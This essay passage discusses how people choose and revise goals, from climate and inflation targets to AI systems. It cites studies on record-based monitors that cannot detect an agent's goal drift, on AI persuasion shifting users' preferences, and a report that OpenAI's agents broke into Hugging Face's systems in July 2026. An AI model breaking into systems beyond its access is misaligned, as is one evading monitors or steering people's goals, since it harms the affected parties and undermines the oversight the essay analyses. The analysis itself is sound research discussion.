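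Choosing what to control also required knowledge of the climate. With only a global average temperature target, a controller could have met it by releasing everything in the north. Tropical rain tends to move towards the warmer hemisphere, so the Sahel could have dried out even with the global average exactly on target. Kravitz and colleagues set a separate target for the temperature difference between the hemispheres because climate scientists already knew about this danger.

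In 2018 Simone Tilmes and colleagues repeated the 2020 targets in a set of 20 simulations. Later studies varied the targets. Jadwiga Richter and colleagues (2022) assumed more moderate emissions, began the releases in 2035 and held warming to about 1.5 degrees above pre-industrial levels. Douglas MacMartin and colleagues (2022) also proposed simulations at 1.0 and 0.5 degrees. Climate models can show how each target would affect the monsoon or Arctic ice, but they can't determine whose preference should prevail if a farmer in Niger and a shipping company in Murmansk want different targets.

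No treaty currently gives any person or body authority to choose a temperature for the Earth. In early 2024, governments at the UN Environment Assembly couldn't agree even to set up a group of experts on the subject, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal. The economist Martin Weitzman described what might happen without such an authority. If three countries wanted to cool the world by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 degrees, and each could afford to do it alone, the third would continue after the other two stopped, until it reached 1.5 degrees. The others would have no easy way to undo the extra cooling. Weitzman called the country that wants the most cooling, and so sets the temperature for everyone, a "free driver". He suggested requiring more than a simple majority of countries to approve any further cooling.

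### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people notice an error and change what they do, from double-loop learning, in which they also question the goal or policy that made the result count as an error. In Argyris's example, a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room falls below 68°F is doing single-loop learning. It would be doing double-loop learning if it could also evaluate whether 68 was the right setting. Ashby's homeostat had two feedback loops but wouldn't qualify as a double-loop learner, because it rewired itself repeatedly without ever evaluating the limit of 45 degrees.

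Argyris thought that most organizations were good at the first kind and bad at the second, mainly because employees learn not to bring up what would embarrass their superiors. In a 1977 article he described a large company that lost more than $100 million on a product before dropping it. At least five people, three of them plant managers, had known six years earlier that the product was a failure. Managers above them softened their early reports, so the bad news didn't get through to the people with the authority to change the goal.

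When a central bank raises interest rates because inflation is too high, it is doing single-loop learning. The Federal Reserve's 2020 review is harder to classify. The committee went beyond adjusting interest rates by questioning how it should treat past misses, but it had ruled out changing the 2% inflation target before the review began. Argyris might have called the target undiscussable. A central banker would answer that discussing the target publicly can itself do harm, and the bond market in July 2026 gives that answer some support.

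New Zealand has revised its goals far more freely. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2019) announced a remit that added support for maximum sustainable employment to the inflation target. Its *Monetary Policy Remit amended* (2023) reports that a new minister had removed the employment goal. The opposition Labour Party has promised to restore it (interest.co.nz, *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate*, 2026). The leader of New Zealand First, a smaller party, also favours restoring it, which the prime minister described as an overture to Labour (interest.co.nz, *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'*, 2026).

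These changes look like double-loop learning by Argyris and Schön's definition, because they concern the goal itself. But it isn't clear that anybody learned anything, since the goal changed when the government did and the parties seem to want roughly what they wanted before. That may be legitimate, because voters who care more about jobs are entitled to a central bank that does too. A goal can change because people have found out what it does or because different people are in charge. Only the first is learning, and the two terms leave out this important difference. One way to tell which has happened is to ask a party what result would make it change its mind.

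### Changing a target in use

As with the two greenhouses, people can't tell from the error that a target is wrong. Evidence against the 2% inflation target has to come from elsewhere, such as the years after 2008, when interest rates were stuck near zero and millions of people were out of work although inflation was only slightly below it. In the climate simulations, the evidence would come from rain gauges and harvests. Somebody has to watch these and understand the system well enough to trace a bad harvest to the target rather than to bad luck.

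Somebody also needs the authority to act on what they find. In the United States, the committee that watches the economy can change its own target, so the authority is close to the information. But a central bank that keeps missing its target could be tempted to move it and declare success. Warsh's approach of meeting the target first and reconsidering it afterwards avoids that suspicion, but it could be expensive. If 3% were the better number, the country would bear the cost of lowering inflation from 3% to 2%, only to raise it again. Leaving the decision to a minister removes the bank's temptation, but the minister might be tempted to raise the target because unexpected inflation shrinks the real value of the government's debts.

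Reaching a new target can be difficult even when everyone agrees on it. In January 2013 the Bank of Japan adopted a 2% inflation target, and that April it promised to reach it in about two years. Inflation didn't reach 2% until 2022, apart from a temporary jump when the government raised sales tax. Moving too fast can be worse. Suppose that releases of sulphur dioxide have been holding back 2 degrees of warming and the world decides it would prefer the warmer climate. If the releases stop at once, most of the 2 degrees arrive within a decade or two. Spreading the change over fifty years still adds 0.4 degrees a decade, faster than the world has warmed recently.

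The pace of revisions also matters. In cascade control, the outer loop, which sets the target, has to be much slower than the inner loop, which meets it. A change in interest rates takes a year or two to have most of its effect on inflation, so a government that rewrites the remit every few years barely gives the bank time to show what the last version did. The Business Times' *RBNZ’s frequent remit adjustments risk policy error, OECD warns* (2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development advises New Zealand to leave its remit unchanged for the full five years between reviews.

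Finally, people make plans around a target, and some of them lose when it changes. After twenty years of 2% inflation, a widow's fixed pension of $1,000 a month would buy what $673 buys today. If the target were raised to 4%, it would buy what $456 buys today, almost a third less than she was counting on. Her neighbour with a fixed-rate mortgage would gain, though both had simply trusted the central bank to keep inflation at 2%. A government could reduce the damage by announcing the change well in advance, so that new pensions and mortgages allow for it. Ten years' notice would protect more people than two, but it would also mean keeping a target the government already thinks is wrong for ten more years.

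## Choosing goals when AI systems do the correcting

The committee that sets an inflation target can follow most of what its staff do to meet it, but people who hand work to AI systems may not be able to follow what those systems do. They may also have less reason to try as the systems get better at fixing their own mistakes. According to the separation claim, people should then concentrate on choosing goals. But AI systems can also influence which goals people choose, and others may be able to ignore people who no longer do any of the work.

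### How people stop setting goals

Chin and colleagues define control as setting and achieving goals, so people can lose it without any machine gaining it. They ask what people would no longer be able to do if they lost control, whereas most writing about losing control of AI concerns machines that people can't restrain. Of their four conditions for control, being able to set and change goals bears most directly on the separation claim.

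People can lose the ability to set goals in three ways. They may lose it entirely, like a patient in a coma or a parliament that can't meet. They may keep only part of it, like a man who applies only for jobs far above his qualifications. He is still setting goals, but as his money runs out he has less chance of reaching even modest ones. Or they may be unable to change a goal they already have. A tourist stuck in traffic who insists on catching his original flight may lose the whole holiday, when a later flight would have saved most of it.

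AI can help or hinder the choice of goals. A navigation system that detects a closed road and offers another route helps a driver change a goal in time, and a small manufacturer can use AI to make instructional videos it could never have afforded otherwise. But a firm that overestimates its AI tools may set goals it can't reach, and one that has paid heavily for a system built around a single purpose may keep that purpose to avoid paying again. Chin and colleagues also imagine a government whose AI border monitoring makes too many errors. The government sends troops to the border while engineers repair the system, and the neighbouring country mistakes this for the start of an attack. Many of their cases are imaginary, and the rest are mostly single incidents, so they show how AI could affect the choice of goals but not how often it does.

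They would let AI help set low-level goals, such as the order of a day's deliveries, as long as somebody checks them. For high-level goals, such as a company's strategy, they suggest that AI should provide analysis but not propose goals. Companies seldom set such goals, so an AI system has few examples to learn from, and it can take years to find out whether a strategy was good. But a board that has chosen three strategies in twenty years has also had little practice. The argument is a reason to be cautious about anybody's strategy, and it doesn't show that people choose better than AI.

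It would also be hard to separate analysis from proposals. The engineers who gave the town council three phosphorus limits didn't recommend any of them, but the council was probably going to choose one of the three.

### When nobody needs to catch mistakes

In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics papers with supporting proof files. Several winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, have warned that using mathematics to test AI can put producing solutions ahead of understanding them. Zhu and colleagues start from cases like this and ask what human understanding would be for if people could add nothing to the machine's own checking. They answer that it would still serve its purposes other than catching faults, including reflective agency, their term for working out what to pursue.

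This supports part of the separation claim, because it gives people a reason to understand goals even if they are no better than a machine at anything. But some of what they call reflective agency is self-knowledge, and the old woman in the back bedroom had that without understanding the heating.

Zhu and colleagues also cite a software developer, Geoffrey Litt, who argues that people who understand a program as it develops get ideas for what to build next, even when they have less need to check the code. If he is right, people can't simply leave the work to a machine and concentrate on choosing goals, because many of their goals come from the work. But Litt's account draws on one practitioner's experience, and nobody has tested how close to the work a person has to stay.

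One of the five designs that Zhu and colleagues propose for AI systems is "branch and compare goals". In the river town, such a system could draw up one plan for trout and another for swimmers, and the council could see what each would involve before committing to either. This is close to how Lindblom's officials discovered what they valued, and nobody has to state a final aim at the start. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their two hypothetical cases, about a new energy technology discovered by AI and a public investment decision, aren't evidence that such designs work.

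### What a system's own record can't show

Once people have chosen a goal, they need a way to tell whether the AI system is still pursuing it. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that reads everything in the system's own record, including its inputs, outputs and logs. They say the system has drifted if the goal it is pursuing differs from the one people authorized.

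Suppose a coding agent has to update a company's payment service through a shortcut called "main". In one run, "main" leads to the payment service. In another, somebody has redirected it to the payroll service, which sends the same replies. The two records are identical, so the monitor has to give the same verdict on both, and one of those verdicts is wrong. The same is true of any two possible runs that leave identical records when only one has drifted. A second monitor reading the same record would not help. The two greenhouses with identical temperature logs posed the same problem, except that the question there was whether 25°C had ever been the right goal.

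Li and colleagues also prove that no method can determine, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever. For any computer program, someone could build an AI system that runs the program and switches goals if the program stops. A method that worked for all such systems would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. So people can't settle the matter in advance for every system and have to check systems while they run.

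To work out how often, let $p$ be the chance that each step is right, given that all the earlier ones were. The chance that $L$ steps in a row are right is then $p^L$. If people want that chance to be at least $\tau$, the longest stretch they can allow between checks is

$$L^* = \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p}$$

rounded down to a whole number.

| Chance that each step is right | Required chance for the whole stretch | Longest stretch between checks |
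|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 68 steps |

As systems become more reliable, the checks can become less frequent. Software can also do the checking, provided it has the outside information it needs.

### Whether people have to authorize the goals

Li and colleagues conclude that for AI systems serving human purposes, human judgement is "an ineliminable structural requirement", because people or institutions must authorize and revise the goals. Their result about records gives this conclusion very little support. It shows that some cases need information from outside the record, but that information needn't come from a person. For example, a trustworthy directory of the company's services would show where "main" leads.

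The proof doesn't assume that the monitor is a machine. A careful engineer who read only the agent's log would do no better than the software. To do better, she would need to know something that wasn't in the log, and that knowledge would help the software too.

The proof also takes the authorized goal as given. A system that faithfully pursued a foolish goal would show no drift. The requirement that people authorize goals comes from the decision to consider only systems that serve human purposes, under a person or institution with authority over the goal. That is a reasonable starting point, but the proof doesn't show that people should keep this authority. Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the question of who may revise a goal normative and leaving society to judge whether the chosen standard is legitimate.

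Sometimes, though, the missing information is in somebody's head. If the tomato grower stops caring about her Saturdays, the controller's record may not change, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her. A machine could also ask her, or guess from how she spends her weekends, but it would still be finding out what she had decided.

Having authority over a decision doesn't guarantee understanding it. Chin and colleagues give an example. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea ran a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, in which soldiers killed people protesting for democracy. Many Koreans thought the slogan mocked the protesters, and the chief executive lost his job. People had the final say at every stage, but none of them noticed the date. Seven took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. Somebody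 reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval. The company says an AI tool wrote it when asked for a phrase to rhyme with an existing one.

### Whether anyone has to ask

Even people who understand their goals perfectly may lose the power to set them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems could do most of the work, firms and governments would have less reason to keep people satisfied, even if nobody changed a law and no AI system had hostile aims. People who lost influence over the economy might then lose influence over the state, because firms could use their wealth to shape laws.

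Suppose the sewage works no longer needs any staff, and a company running a large AI data centre pays nine-tenths of the town's taxes. The company wants a looser phosphorus limit because that would make its waste water cheaper to treat. The townspeople have followed the fourth step of the separation claim and saved their understanding for goals. They have studied the table and still want 0.10. They can vote for it, but the council knows that the company, unlike the anglers, might move away.

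Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast based on incentives, and the historical evidence is mixed. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments are very cautious about changing their pensions. But retired people vote and have savings and working relatives, so they aren't a clear example of people whom nobody needs.

For now, AI companies report that people still choose the goals. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. *Research acceleration*, the announcement, added that "people still set our research priorities". People also still do some of the correcting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the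 agents completed successfully.

Anthropic, another AI company, publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Neither the statement nor the index shows how well the people in charge understand the options they are choosing between, or how many of their priorities were first suggested by AI.

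### Telling a machine what one wants

People who hand over a long piece of work have to explain what it is for. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who were early AI users to describe the same project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The participants gave the colleague a general aim and left the method open, but gave the AI long lists of steps, checks and rules about when to stop. One participant expected that an AI system "will just steamroll right ahead" unless told otherwise.

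This small study looked at what people expected, and nobody ran the instructions to see whether they were necessary. But if people do write this way, they have to settle the details of a goal before they have seen any results. The participants would have preferred an AI system that questioned their goals at the start and objected to unclear requests. Petridis and colleagues suggest that it could also produce a rough draft early, so that people can find out what they want by reacting to it.

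People often don't know their own goals well enough to write them down. In experiments by Samuel Bond and colleagues (2008), people who listed their objectives for an important decision left out nearly half of those they later recognized as relevant to them. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues draw on this work to argue that AI systems should keep an explicit record of what each task is for. The record would link a request to the wider aims behind it and separate goals the person has approved from goals the system has only guessed. People could change the record as they learned more.

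Such a record could prevent much confusion, although its designers haven't yet shown that it does. It could also give a guess more weight than it deserves. A manager who sees "reduce staff costs" on a neat diagram of her goals may approve it because it sounds like something she would want. Molinaro and colleagues report research in which AI systems influenced what users asked for, sometimes without their noticing. They also describe a study in which people were less likely to act on goals written by AI than on goals they had set themselves, even though the AI's goals were just as relevant and better worded. People seem to care more about a goal if they helped set it, so a system that chooses for them may leave them with goals they don't pursue.

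### Rules designed by AI and chosen by vote

The best-known experiment on choosing rules with AI appears in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Raphael Koster and colleagues had people play an investment game in groups of four. Each player received coins, often with one player getting far more than the rest, and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. The table shows how three simple rules would divide the fund if the players put in 10 coins altogether, which would grow to 16.

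| Player | Coins at the start | Coins put in | Equal shares | By coins put in | By proportion of own coins put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2.7 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to find a rule that would win votes, using simulated players that imitated people's behavior in earlier games. Its rule was closest to the one in the last column, but it gave very little to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. Real players tried this rule and an alternative for several rounds each, then voted. A majority preferred the AI's rule to each of the three simple ones.

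The players didn't need to understand the rule or predict its effects, because they had played under it. This is good evidence that people can choose well without much understanding when they can try each option quickly and easily. But a game lasts only minutes, and a country that tried out tax systems this way would need many years for each.

In the experiment, the AI system chose the rule, but the researchers chose its top-level goal, which was to win as many votes as possible. Three of the four players in the table do better under the last rule than under the middle one, so they would probably vote for it. Player A, however, would get back barely half of what she put in. If the researchers had told the system to make the fund as large as possible, or to protect whoever did worst, it might have found a different rule.

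In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues gave an AI system a different goal, to maximize players' total gains from a common resource. The system divided the resource among the players, who could return some of their share with interest or keep it all. It learned to be more generous when the resource was plentiful and to give less for a while to players who kept everything. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain, which the players preferred. So people may care about understanding a rule as well as about what they get from it, although the two rules also differed in other ways.

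Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) used AI to help people agree on a position instead of a rule. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question, and an AI system drafted a joint statement, then revised it in response to their criticism. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. But agreement on a statement doesn't show that anyone has foreseen its consequences. A group could agree on a phosphorus limit of 0.04, for example, even though the river can't meet it.

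### How AI help affects the people who choose

An AI system that helps people choose can also change what they prefer. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked about 300 Americans to act as a mayor and divide money between schools, public safety, welfare and veterans' services. They could discuss the budget with a chatbot, which the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. People who talked to a biased chatbot moved their budgets towards its side, even when they supported the other party. Those who knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

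A longer study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) tested personal advice on 2,302 people in Britain. Three-quarters of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. Weeks afterwards, they were no happier than a control group, though the advice wasn't obviously bad.

Chatbots can also be very persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to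 donate real money. Both studies measured how persuasive AI systems could be when instructed to persuade. A chatbot that isn't set up to persuade may have much less effect, but users can't easily tell which kind they have.

AI can also affect what people learn. Chin and colleagues cite three trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant that the researchers later took away without warning. After losing it, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the fractions test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. The form of the help seems to matter a great deal. Zhu and colleagues contrast two studies, one in which students with unrestricted AI help later did worse on their own and another in which a carefully designed AI tutor improved learning. In the first study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) also tested a version that gave hints instead of answers,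 which largely avoided the harm.

These results are about fractions, which are very different from rivers and budgets, so they are only suggestive about goals. They suggest that a council would learn more from an AI system that made it guess the effect of a limit before showing the answer, though the council would also spend longer in meetings.

### Whether AI advisers could supply the understanding

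If a council can rely on engineers to tell it what each phosphorus limit would do, it could presumably rely on an AI adviser too. The adviser might well be better than the engineers. It could have noticed that the table had no column for bacteria and forecast what would happen if the town paid the farmers to use less fertilizer. The council would still have to decide what it wanted, but it would need to know very little about rivers.

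This is a serious objection to the idea that choosing goals takes a lot of human understanding. The usual reply is that people must be able to judge the advice, and they don't seem to be very good at it. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments that paired people with AI systems. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. If people had known when to follow the AI and when to overrule it, the pairs should have done at least as well as the better of the two.

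Given that result, it may be best to let the more accurate forecaster work alone on a plain forecast, such as next month's river flow. But the experiments don't support doing the same for goals, because there is no correct answer to how much the town should care about trout, so there is nothing to score accuracy against.

People can judge an adviser without understanding the subject if they have seen enough of its forecasts come true. If an adviser predicts the phosphorus level every week, people can check 52 forecasts within a year. But if it predicts how the townspeople will feel about their river in ten years, the council will have to decide before anyone can check the forecast. Track records are therefore most useful for the small, frequent choices that Chin and colleagues would already let AI help make.

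The council could ask a second adviser, but two systems that learned from the same documents may both miss whatever those documents leave out. It could also ask each adviser to argue its case, but these systems can be so persuasive that a convincing argument may only show which adviser is better at arguing.

AI advisers could greatly reduce what people need to know about the system they are choosing goals for, but people would need to know how far to trust the adviser in a case unlike any it has dealt with before. That is a prediction about an untried change, so it requires understanding in the sense used here, but of the adviser rather than the river. Understanding the adviser might be less work, since one adviser could help with hundreds of decisions. It might also be harder than understanding the river, because an adviser can sound convincing even when it is wrong.

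### When correcting needs an explanation

The separation claim also assumes that correcting a system takes little understanding, which isn't always true of AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, it took both outside investigators and OpenAI's own staff to explain what had happened. An operator can often stop a misbehaving system without knowing the cause, but someone usually has to find the cause to prevent the same thing from happening again.

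The explanation may also show that the fault was in the goal. Chin and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in 1986 because a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. An engineer could attribute the accident to the seal and design one that tolerates cold. But the official inquiry also found that NASA had been under pressure to launch often, which a better seal would not have changed. The goal of launching quickly had begun to conflict with that of launching safely.

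People therefore need some understanding to tell whether a problem calls for a correction or a new goal. If the grower with the scale complained about her heavy, watery tomatoes, a technician could test the sensors, the valve and the software and truthfully tell her that everything was working.
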